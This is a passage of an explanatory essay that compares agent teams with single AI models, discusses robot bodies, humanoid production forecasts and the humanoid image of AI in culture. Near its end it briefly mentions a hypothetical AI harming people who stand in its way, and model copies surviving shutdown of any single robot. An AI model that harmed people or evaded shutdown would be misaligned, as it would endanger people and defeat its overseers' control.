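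Evans and colleagues' evidence from current AI concerns what happens inside a single model. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason at length before they answer, often write out something like a debate, in which different voices question and correct one another. The researchers prompted and strengthened these debates, and report that the debates caused part of the models' advantage on hard problems. Other models began writing such debates when developers rewarded them only for correct answers.

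These results suggest that arguing from several points of view improves reasoning. But the voices all came from one copy of one model, so the results also support the reply that a single system can play many roles. The historical argument has a similar weakness. People couldn't enlarge or copy their brains, so cooperation was their main way to achieve more, but AI developers can improve the individual model as well as the group.

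### One agent against a team

Researchers have to compare a team of agents with a single agent that has the same resources to find out whether the team adds anything. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* with nine models, from small ones up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave every system the same instructions and tools and a similar amount of reasoning, about 4,800 tokens per attempt.

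They tested four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct discussion between agents. The table gives average success rates across the models.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
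|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

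Averaged over all teams and tasks, the change from using a team was −0.3%, or practically nothing.

Records of the agents' work show why the results differed so much. In the financial task, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these things one after another and examined less material.

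In Minecraft, a single agent that had to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into position and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful, while the others used up part of the budget on messages. Teams therefore help most when parts of a task can be done at the same time and then combined, and they hurt performance when each step depends on the one before.

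Genewein and colleagues similarly observe that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. A team that succeeds only because it works in parallel may finish sooner or search more widely, but it hasn't gained a kind of ability that its members lack.

### What a team costs

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a single agent needed about 7 turns of reasoning per task, while decentralised teams needed 26, centralised teams 28 and hybrid teams 44. Per token, the single agent succeeded about three times as often as a centralised or decentralised team and five times as often as a hybrid one. Overall success rates were similar, so the teams must have used more tokens in total. The equal budget apparently covered reasoning but not all the messages between agents, in which case the comparison favoured the teams.

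Larger teams need much more computation. The number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling a team about tripled the turns. By this formula, ten agents would need 157 turns. Kim and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report that token use increased 15-fold with agents.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members. Larger teams used more tokens, both per agent and in total. These figures measure token use, so they don't show whether eight agents wrote the best software. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends judging an additional agent much as a firm might judge an additional employee, by comparing what it adds with what it costs.

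### When a single agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues propose a simple rule, which is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 · P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The likely reason is that a capable agent leaves few mistakes for others to correct, while the cost of coordination stays the same.

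The exact threshold is doubtful, because the 0.040 could easily be zero or negative and the 0.236 is no longer clearly significant once the analysis allows for the small number of benchmarks. The table also contains exceptions. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and most teams did no better than a single agent on the command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34% of the time. The rule still matched 94% of the results for individual models on the software and command-line tasks, though each test had only 20 problems.

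Kim and colleagues report that independent teams "amplify" errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for centralised ones. The 17-fold figure is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, and is easy to misread as a failure rate. Counted by task, independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent.

All the models in the main experiment are at least a year old. Stronger models would presumably succeed alone on more of these tasks, so teamwork would improve the results less, although it could help again on harder tasks. The experiment included at most nine agents, working in teams that researchers had designed. A patchwork AGI might consist of millions of agents that choose their own partners, and results from small teams are weak evidence of how such a network would behave.

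### Why identical copies add less than their number suggests

Asking many copies the same question helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose n copies each estimate a quantity, σ² is the variance of each copy's error, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The variance of the error in their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging shrinks the part of the error that differs between copies, (1 − ρ)/n, but leaves the shared part, ρ, unchanged.

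| Correlation ρ | Variance left with 10 copies | Variance left with 1,000 copies | Independent estimates worth the same as 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 10.1% | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50.05% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 90.01% | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies only halve the variance and are worth no more than two independent estimates.

Voting can even lower accuracy. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a model might be right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, so a single copy averages 60%. If 101 copies vote, the majority is almost always right on the easier half but right only about 2% of the time on the harder half, so the group scores about 51%. Voting cancels out the copies' random errors, but it also makes the answer they all lean toward nearly certain to win, even when that answer is wrong.

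Copies are much more useful when something can check their answers. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 10% chance of success and a program can verify proofs, 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one correct proof.

The value of ρ for real models depends on the task. Kim and colleagues found that agents' outputs had average similarities between 0.41 and 0.50, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. These figures can't be used as ρ, because two agents' outputs may be similar when both are correct. Using models from different companies should lower the correlation, but perhaps not by much, since Prunty and colleagues' results suggest that such models share many weaknesses.

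Mixing models has also had disappointing results so far. On the web-search task, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model. Mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. Among Anthropic's models, however, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for an all-strong team. The comparison covered only 13 combinations, many of which paired a strong model with a weak one, so it provides little evidence about teams whose members are equally good but solve problems differently.

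### The case for diversity

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that diverse teams of AI agents are the best route to major discoveries. They think a diverse group searches more widely, is slower to settle on a wrong answer, and can include both cautious and bold members, while a single investigator would find it hard to be both.

Two searchers can succeed together where each would fail alone. In an invented example, six solutions stand in a row, with values 3, 5, 4, 7, 6 and 9. Ann can compare her current solution only with the next one to the right, and Bob can compare his only with the one two places to the right. Both start at the left and move only if the value improves. Ann reaches 5 and stops, because the next value is 4. Bob goes from 3 to 4 to 6 and stops, because there is nothing two places further on. If they take turns,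 each starting where the other got stuck, they reach 9, whereas a hundred copies of Ann would all stop at 5.

Singer and Garzino Demo cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 proof that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem solvers. The proof depends on strong conditions. One is that wherever the search gets stuck short of the best solution, someone in the pool of possible members must be able to find an improvement. Copies of one model may fail this condition because they are likely to get stuck in the same places.

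They use research on stomach ulcers as an example of settling too early. For decades some researchers blamed excess acid and others blamed bacteria. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on the bacterial explanation nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published strong evidence that bacteria were responsible. If every researcher had weighed the 1954 study in the same way, the correct explanation might have disappeared for much longer.

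A scientific community made up of copies of one model could run this risk. But the example doesn't show that diversity requires different models. An operator could instruct some copies to pursue unpopular hypotheses and give them different evidence and separate budgets. It isn't known whether assigned disagreement would work as well as real differences in training. The discoveries that Singer and Garzino Demo describe also came from human researchers, none of whom could do the work of a whole field, and a much more capable model might need colleagues less.

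### How anyone would recognise it

A company can test a new model before releasing it, but a network of agents has no release date and may have no owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks no single member can solve alone, in enough areas to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also watch for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

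A fair test would, like Kim and colleagues' comparison, set the group against a single member given the whole group's tools, information and budget. If that member could do the same work, the general ability would belong to it and the group would only add speed. The test would have to cover many kinds of tasks, because a team that excels at financial reports may fail at crafting a wall.

It would also be hard to decide where the network ends. Agents join and leave, and many of them use the same search engines and databases. It is even harder to account for the people involved. A technician who replaces a cable at the network's request contributes almost nothing to its thinking, but an expert who tells it which problem to work on may be responsible for much of its apparent intelligence. An observer who saw only the finished work could not tell which kind of help the network had received.

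## What robot bodies add and how fast they can multiply

A network of software agents needs someone to replace a broken cable. Robots could take over such work, and how well they do it affects whether AI surpasses people at physical skills as well as mental ones. Robots also add to the number of machines, but they multiply much more slowly than copies of a program. Some researchers think a machine can't become generally intelligent without a body.

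### Whether intelligence needs a body

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for giving AI a body in papers from 1990 and 1991. Many AI programs of the time reasoned about a description of the world that a person had prepared, such as a list of rooms and doors. Brooks thought this left out the hardest part, which is recognizing that something is a door. He proposed starting with simple machines that sense and act, then adding more complex abilities. His six-legged robot Genghis could walk over rough ground without a map because its legs reacted to what they touched.

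Another argument, made by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in 1990, is that words can have meaning only if at least some of them connect directly to things a mind can perceive. Someone who knows no Chinese, for example, can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition consists of more Chinese words.

Yann LeCun considers sensory data more important than limbs. He estimates a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that AI needs to learn how the world works from data such as video. But most of those bytes repeat what the child saw a moment earlier, and people who are blind from birth are no less intelligent than others.

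Language models have no bodies, yet they can solve research-level mathematics problems, which refutes the claim that abstract reasoning requires a body of one's own. But the models learned from text by people who had bodies and wrote about what they saw and touched, so bodies may still matter. Success in mathematics also doesn't show that a model can learn physical skills from text.

Current results suggest that much of physical skill has to come from something other than abstract reasoning. *WorldLeague* (2026) tested 13 AI systems on 60 simulated robot tasks, and counted a task as a success only if the system reached the whole goal without breaking any of the task's rules. The best system, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded on only 13 of the 60 tasks, although it scored almost 98% on the abstract games of ARC-AGI-3.

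### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests, but that it was very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought over far less time. People see and move without conscious effort, so they underestimate how much computation these skills take.

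One criticism is that the paradox depends on which tasks people choose to talk about.

| | Easy for computers | Hard for computers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Remembering a phone number | Folding a shirt |
| Hard for people | Multiplying twelve-digit numbers | Running a company well |

Moravec's examples come from the top-right and bottom-left boxes. Tasks in the other two boxes attract less attention because they are less surprising, and nobody has a complete list of tasks that would show which boxes contain the most.

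The evolutionary explanation also has exceptions, such as face recognition, a very old skill that computers now perform about as well as people. The amount of training data may better explain why robots lag at physical tasks, because the internet contains billions of photographs of faces but hardly any records of what fingers feel as they fold a shirt. If missing data is the obstacle, robots could catch up as companies record more, but if the skill itself is difficult, they may stay behind for a long time.

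### From a camera image to a movement

A language model that can interpret images is not enough to control a robot well. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a test that gave general models a few example movements and had them write out new ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 51% of the time in simulation. Gemini Robotics-ER, a version with better spatial understanding, succeeded 65% of the time, both in simulation and on real robots. According to the report, the extra steps between the model's reasoning and the robot's motors limit this approach, especially on tasks that need dexterity.

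A vision-language-action model removes some of those steps by producing the movements itself. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models.

Suppose someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen. A planning model turns this into a smaller instruction, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can then draw what the robot's cameras should see when that step is finished. These pictures show details that are hard to put into words. π0.7 receives the smaller instruction, the pictures, recent images from up to four cameras and the positions of the robot's joints.

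It then produces a series of 50 small movements, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots because they take 50 commands a second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before it switches to a newer series based on fresh images, so it can correct itself two or three times a second. A simple controller works out how hard each motor must push to reach the next position.

In training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the average of

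log π(a | o, C)

Here, a is a series of movements from the training data, o is the robot's recent observations, and C is the instruction and other context. The formula rewards the model for giving a high probability to the movements that a person or robot actually made in that situation.

The part that generates movements turns random numbers into a plausible movement in five steps, rather than simply averaging the movements in its data. If half the people in the data reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement would knock the cup over. Two other models from 2025, Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, also combine a part that interprets images and language with one that generates movements.

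### Where the training data come from

Companies have to produce much of the data themselves, often by having people steer robots by remote control. Physical Intelligence recorded many kinds of robots in laboratories and homes. It also used videos people filmed from their own point of view, and images and text from the web.

π0.7 also learned from failed attempts and from the robots' own earlier work. Training on bad examples would normally make a model worse, so people labelled the recordings with a quality score from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. When the robot works, its instructions ask for quality 5, high speed and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues removed the labels in one version of the model and the recordings of earlier robot tests in another, and both versions did worse on every task they compared.

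Video of people could be a much cheaper source of training data, since it needs no robot. *PhysBrain* (2025) trained a model on first-person human video before adapting it to robots. The model succeeded 67.4% of the time on simulated tasks, compared with 57.1% for a version of NVIDIA's GR00T trained on much more robot data. A more careful comparison, between models of the same design, showed a smaller gain on simulated kitchen tasks, from 47.8% to 49.75%. Human video seems to help, but it doesn't yet replace practice on robots.

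### One model for many bodies

A single model can control different robots if its training includes several of them. Ai and colleagues tested this by running the model π0.7 on a pair of industrial arms that were longer and heavier than most of the arms in its training data. The model folded a T-shirt, although its training data had no recordings of these arms folding laundry, and the arms stood at the sides of the table and had to grip the cloth differently. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls carrying skills over from one robot to another "motion transfer".

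Robots with different shapes can therefore pool their experience. A laundry robot that drops a shirt can add to the training data for a kitchen robot, and the operator can install the next version of the model on both. People can't share a practised movement this way. The differences between the robots in these tests were limited, though. All of Physical Intelligence's arms ended in a simple gripper with two parallel jaws, so the results provide little evidence about whether skills would transfer to a five-fingered hand.

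### How robots do in unfamiliar places

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying objects or wiping up a spill, and did much better than the company's earlier models. Long series are difficult because each step is another chance to fail. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete all six steps only 74% of the time.

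Some tasks were new to the model. In one, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person told it what to do at each step. The researchers could then use this coaching to train the planning model so that the robot could do the task without help.

At folding the T-shirt, π0.7 matched the first attempts of expert operators steering the same arms by remote control. This standard is easy to meet, because the operators were using an unfamiliar machine with two grippers and couldn't feel the cloth. Most people would fold a shirt much faster with their own hands. Physical Intelligence also tested its own model on tasks it had chosen, many of which the model had been trained on. This may partly explain why its results look so much better than those in *WorldLeague*.

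### Brooks on touch

Brooks, who also co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that this kind of training will produce dexterous hands. He has called the idea of humanoid robots as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, because video records how a hand moves but not what it feels. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people use them constantly without noticing. Someone with numb fingertips takes several times as long to pick up and light a match, even while watching their hands.

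π0.7 is probably the best reply so far. It has no touch sensors, but it can make espresso, peel vegetables and build a cardboard box. Cameras on the robot's wrists can show whether an object is slipping. The joints also provide some indirect information about touch, because a gripper that stops before it is fully closed must be holding something.

These tasks take place in plain view, however. A robot can't rely on cameras to find a key in a pocket or start a nut on a bolt behind a panel. Brooks's argument is also about today's humanoids and how companies train them, so a robot that learned such tasks with good touch sensors and plenty of touch data would not refute it. The evidence so far suggests that he underestimated how much robots can do by sight, but it doesn't show that they can match a human hand without touch.

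### How many robots there are

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. They installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics [IFR], 2026). The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. It also counted almost 250,000 new professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,000 moved goods (IFR, 2026).

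Estimates for humanoids vary much more.

| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | 7,000 | – |
| Omdia | 13,000 | – |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | 22,000 |
| IDC | 18,000 | 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | – | over 30,000 |

The IFR figure, from The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, is low partly because it excludes consumer and military robots. The other 2025 figures come from Omdia, as reported by TechNode (2026), Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2025) and Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. For 2026, the IDC figure comes from Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), and the other three come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid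 Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The alliance's count covers only Chinese companies, yet it is higher than every worldwide estimate.

The differences arise partly because people disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Agibot, the largest maker, sells some robots with a human-like upper body on wheels. Its rival Unitree says these shouldn't count, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The IFR doesn't require a humanoid to have legs.

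Few humanoids do ordinary work so far. Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, reported by El Diario Web, show that only 12.8% went to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics, while 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and data collection, and 19% to guiding visitors in public places. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a Smart Analytics Global finding that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments. The two results seem to differ but may be compatible. If "commercial" includes entertainment and guiding, Counterpoint's shares for industrial and commercial uses also total about 70%. Carmakers have mostly tried out fewer than a hundred humanoids each, and often fewer than ten.

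### From thousands to a billion

If the number of robots doubles every T years, the time it takes to grow from N to one billion is

years = T · log₂(1,000,000,000 / N)

Counterpoint's figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to 38,000 humanoids. The table compares this with a rounder guess of 20,000 and with 76,000, in case the true number is twice as high.

| Humanoids at the start | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
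|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 7.8 years | 15.6 years | 31.2 years |
| 38,000 | 7.3 years | 14.7 years | 29.4 years |
| 76,000 | 6.8 years | 13.7 years | 27.4 years |

The disagreement about today's numbers therefore hardly matters. If there are twice as many humanoids today, reaching a given population takes only one fewer doubling, but a change in the doubling time can move the date by decades.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that humanoid production has recently doubled about every six months. They think this pace is unusual, because production started from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. For 2030, Smart Analytics Global forecasts shipments of half a million humanoids, while Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million.

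Doubling also becomes harder to sustain as the numbers grow. Going from half a billion humanoids to a billion in one year would require building 500 million, more than five times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes annually. Robots also wear out. If each lasted ten years, a population of a billion would need 100 million replacements a year to stay the same size.

Software doesn't need to grow this way. Once a model is finished, an operator can load it onto every suitable chip available within hours, and the chips that trained it can already run hundreds of thousands of copies. After that, the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, which also come from factories. A new AI model for robots can reach every compatible robot just as quickly, so a whole fleet could become more skilled overnight, though doubling the fleet's size would take longer.

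### Whether AI could speed up production

AI might shorten the doubling time by running factories better and eventually by controlling robots that build other robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, which they think could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the system of factories and machines can copy itself about once a year. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry and similarly estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

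The reasoning behind such estimates fits into a short formula:

doubling time = ln 2 / (s·y − δ)

Here y is the value of goods that a dollar's worth of machines can produce in a year, s is the share of those goods that goes into building more machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. With invented values of y = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the machines double in one year if all their output goes into new machines. If people consume half the output, doubling takes 2.3 years.

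The formula assumes that no single input limits production. Humanoids currently depend on high-precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that a typical humanoid needs six reducers of one important type, and that the world makes about 3 million of these a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, they would supply only about 500,000 robots a year. More complex hands might triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Cameras and batteries, in contrast, are plentiful enough for a much larger industry.

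Elon Musk has said that almost all the parts of Tesla's Optimus robot are new and have no supply chain yet, according to the Bulgarian news article *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* by Таралеж. Estimates based on the supply of existing parts may therefore be too optimistic for some designs.

Denain and Rivière think building a robot factory could take six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, but two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's largest plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run the factories.

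Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly production rose after sudden demand. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. American synthetic rubber took four years to go from almost nothing to a full industry, even with huge government spending. They judge that if robots became very useful at the end of 2027, factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly make 5 to 10 million. Their estimate assumes that people run the factories, so it leaves out the effect that Hadshar and Davidson consider most important. But robots can speed up factory work only after factories have built a large number of them, so the first few years would probably look much the same.

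Brooks thinks the price of robots will also fall far more slowly than the price of computing, because a chip can store a number with ever less material, while a robot that lifts a heavy box needs strong parts. In a talk that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes, Brooks guessed that today's robots might be four times larger than they need to be, which would allow prices to fall fourfold. The price of four-legged robots has already fallen more than that. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers sell them for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics, with the cheapest at about $1,600. The products aren't identical, but the price difference suggests that cheaper manufacturing can cut prices even if robots don't shrink.

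### Why build a robot in human shape

The main argument for humanoid robots is that people have built homes and workplaces to fit human bodies. A robot with legs, arms and hands could climb stairs, open doors and use the same screwdrivers as a person. Videos of people are also easier to use as training data if the robot moves like a person. A single design that can do many jobs could also sell in very large numbers, which would make each robot cheaper.

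A machine built for a single job usually does it better than a humanoid. A robot arm bolted to the floor is stronger and more precise than a humanoid's arm, and it can't fall over. Wheels use less energy than legs on a flat floor. A drone can inspect a roof without a ladder, and a self-driving car doesn't need a robot in the driver's seat. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* points out that humanoids in factories have to compete with such machines on speed, energy use and maintenance costs.

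Legs also create a safety problem. A humanoid has to keep shifting its weight to stay upright, and it falls if its motors fail. A robot twice as tall as another of the same design weighs about eight times as much and falls from twice the height, so it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy. A small humanoid may therefore be safe around children even if a full-sized one isn't.

Denain and Rivière's estimates show how rare the human shape still is.

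| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

For every humanoid, factories made about 35 robot arms, 1,000 drones and 2,000 wheeled robots. These ratios reflect what robots could do when each needed a simple task and a fixed program. A model that can control any body might make humanoids more useful, because it could use their versatility. It would also make the other shapes more useful. π0.7 already does housework with two arms on a wheeled base.

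A humanoid is most likely to be worth the extra cost where one machine has to do many different jobs in a place with stairs and narrow doors, such as an old house. A warehouse owner can level the floor and buy a separate machine for each task. Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither today's humanoids nor people. He predicts that many will have wheels, some will have more or fewer than two arms, and their makers will still call them humanoids.

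## How the humanoid picture of AI compares with the evidence

Humanoids are a tiny share of the world's robots, and most AI systems have no body at all. Yet white humanoid robots, glowing brains and blue backgrounds dominate the pictures of AI in stock-photo libraries, as Chubb and Çetin (2022) complain in *We need better AI imagery for better science communication*. News editors sometimes put a robot above a story about technology that has nothing to do with robots, a habit that the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem criticises in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*

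### What AI brings to mind

How many people think of robots when asked about AI depends heavily on the question. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 British adults, 622 of whom described AI as they would to a friend. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey asks for the one word that best represents how people feel about AI. *What Do Children Think About AI?* (Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher, 2026) asked 233 Cypriot pupils aged 9 to 12 to draw an example of AI and then pick out AI systems from eight pictures. *Allied Health Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in the Clinical Setting* (2024) reports what health workers understood AI to mean.

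| Who answered | Task | Share that involved robots |
|---|---|---|
| 233 pupils | Pick the pictures that show AI | 85% |
| The same pupils | Draw an example of AI | 33% |
| 622 British adults | Describe AI to a friend | 25% |
| Health workers (220 answers) | Say what AI means | 4% |
| 3,225 British adults | Give one word for their feelings about AI | 3% |

The pupils could pick several pictures, and 74% of them also chose ChatGPT, so a robot seems to be only part of most pupils' idea of AI. When they drew AI, 77 drew robots and 58 drew devices such as phones and laptops. Only seven of the 180 invited schools took part, so these pupils may not be typical even of Cyprus. More of the British adults described computers that think, learn or make decisions (42%) than mentioned robots. The 3% in the last row is low partly because people were asked about their feelings, which led to answers such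 as "scary", the most common word.

People who say "robot" may not be thinking of a human shape. *Have You Ever Seen a Robot?*, a study of children's drawings of imaginary robots, found that most were humanoid, but the drawings ranged from human-shaped figures to purely mechanical ones.

People also seem to be associating AI with robots less often. In the UK government survey, 228 people answered "robot" in 2022, 151 in 2023 and 103 in 2024. A smaller sample doesn't explain the fall, because the number who answered "scary" rose from 292 to 444 over the same period. *Free word association analysis of students' perception of artificial intelligence* (2025) compares 526 German school students who answered before the release of ChatGPT with 310 who answered afterwards. "Robot" was the most common association overall, but the second group mentioned ChatGPT and other digital assistants much more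 often. The second group was also almost two years younger on average, which may explain some of the difference. Neither survey covers the past two years, when chatbot use and humanoid production have both grown.

Newspapers may illustrate AI with robots less often than their critics suppose. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) examined 818 images that six German print publications used with articles about AI in 2019 and 2022–23, and found that the main subject was people, not robots. This is consistent with the complaints about stock libraries, because an editor can choose a photograph of a researcher or a politician instead of a stock image of a robot.

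### Where the picture comes from

The humanoid picture of AI is much older than computers. In Homer's *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has golden servants who look like living girls and can think and speak. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", is about artificial workers who rebel and destroy their masters. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report based on four workshops with more than 150 experts, traces this history and offers several explanations for the human shape.

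People in the West generally regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they tend to give human form to any other intelligent being they imagine, whether an angel or a machine. Writers also imagine machines in human jobs. C-3PO in *Star Wars*, for example, works as a translator and diplomat and has a metal body shaped like a human's. Films and television also need bodies to show on screen, and viewers can easily sympathise with the robots in the series *Westworld* because human actors play them.

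Japanese fiction also usually gives AI a body, but the machine is more often a friend or a tool. The robot boy Astro Boy, for example, is a friendly hero. Fiction can therefore give AI a human shape without making it a violent threat.

Money helps keep the humanoid picture of AI in use. Film studios prefer projects that resemble earlier successes, and a new *Terminator* film was still on the way in 2018, 34 years after the first. Journalists short of time choose images readers will recognise at once. The Royal Society report says many British news outlets usually illustrate stories about AI safety with the Terminator. Better subjects are also hard to find, because nobody can photograph a model's abilities and a data centre looks much the same whatever its computers are doing. Some projects now offer alternatives. AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025) describes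 a 38-page guide to illustrating AI with pictures from historical archives.

Human psychology probably contributes to the humanoid picture of AI too. Researchers have long found that people readily attribute mental states, including experiences, to computers and AI, according to a review of earlier work in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). If people already think of a program as somebody, it is natural for them to imagine it with a face and a body.

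### Five assumptions behind the picture

Someone who imagines AI as a humanoid robot is likely to make five assumptions, each of which is partly right.

| Assumption | What the evidence supports | Where it is partly right |
|---|---|---|
| Each body has its own mind | One model can control many robots, and most copies of models have no body | Each copy has its own context, so two robots with the same model can behave differently |
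| AI has a human shape | In 2025 factories made about 2,000 wheeled robots for every humanoid | Humanoid production has recently doubled about every six months, and people have built homes and workplaces to fit human bodies |
| AI has human motives | An AI system's goals depend on its training and instructions, and could in principle be almost anything | Language models learn from human writing and can imitate human feelings |
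| AI is about as capable as a person | Models can solve research-level mathematics problems but fail at most tasks in a simulated robot test | On some everyday questions, people and the best models both give over 90% correct answers |
| AI is dangerous because it is physically strong | AI systems have shown great skill at hacking and persuasion, which need no body | A robot can injure someone by falling on them, and AI can guide weapons |

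The first assumption matters most for how a threat might end. Film heroes can save themselves by destroying the robot, but destroying a real robot would leave intact any copies of its model in other robots and data centres. Shutting down every copy would be more effective, but this may be impossible if thousands of people have downloaded the model.

The human shape is also a poor guide to which jobs AI can do. Part of the film robot C-3PO's job is translation, which needs only software on a phone. A robot that unloads a dishwasher needs a body, but not necessarily a human-shaped one.

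Stories about machine rebellion usually give the machines a human motive, such as anger at their masters. The Royal Society report connects the fear of domination by AI with human history, in which some groups have justified ruling others by claiming to be more intelligent. But a machine could be dangerous without resenting anyone, so a person looking for signs of anger might miss the danger. Bostrom's imaginary AI, whose only goal is to count grains of sand, could harm people because they were in the way. Human motives still matter in real systems, because people give AI agents many of their tasks, and someone with a grudge could give an agent a harmful one.

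Of the humanoid picture's assumptions, the one that fits the evidence least well is that AI matches humans across different abilities. A film robot can usually walk, talk and reason at least as well as the people around it. Claude Fable 5.2 is excellent at unfamiliar computer games but fails at most simulated robot tasks, a combination no person has.

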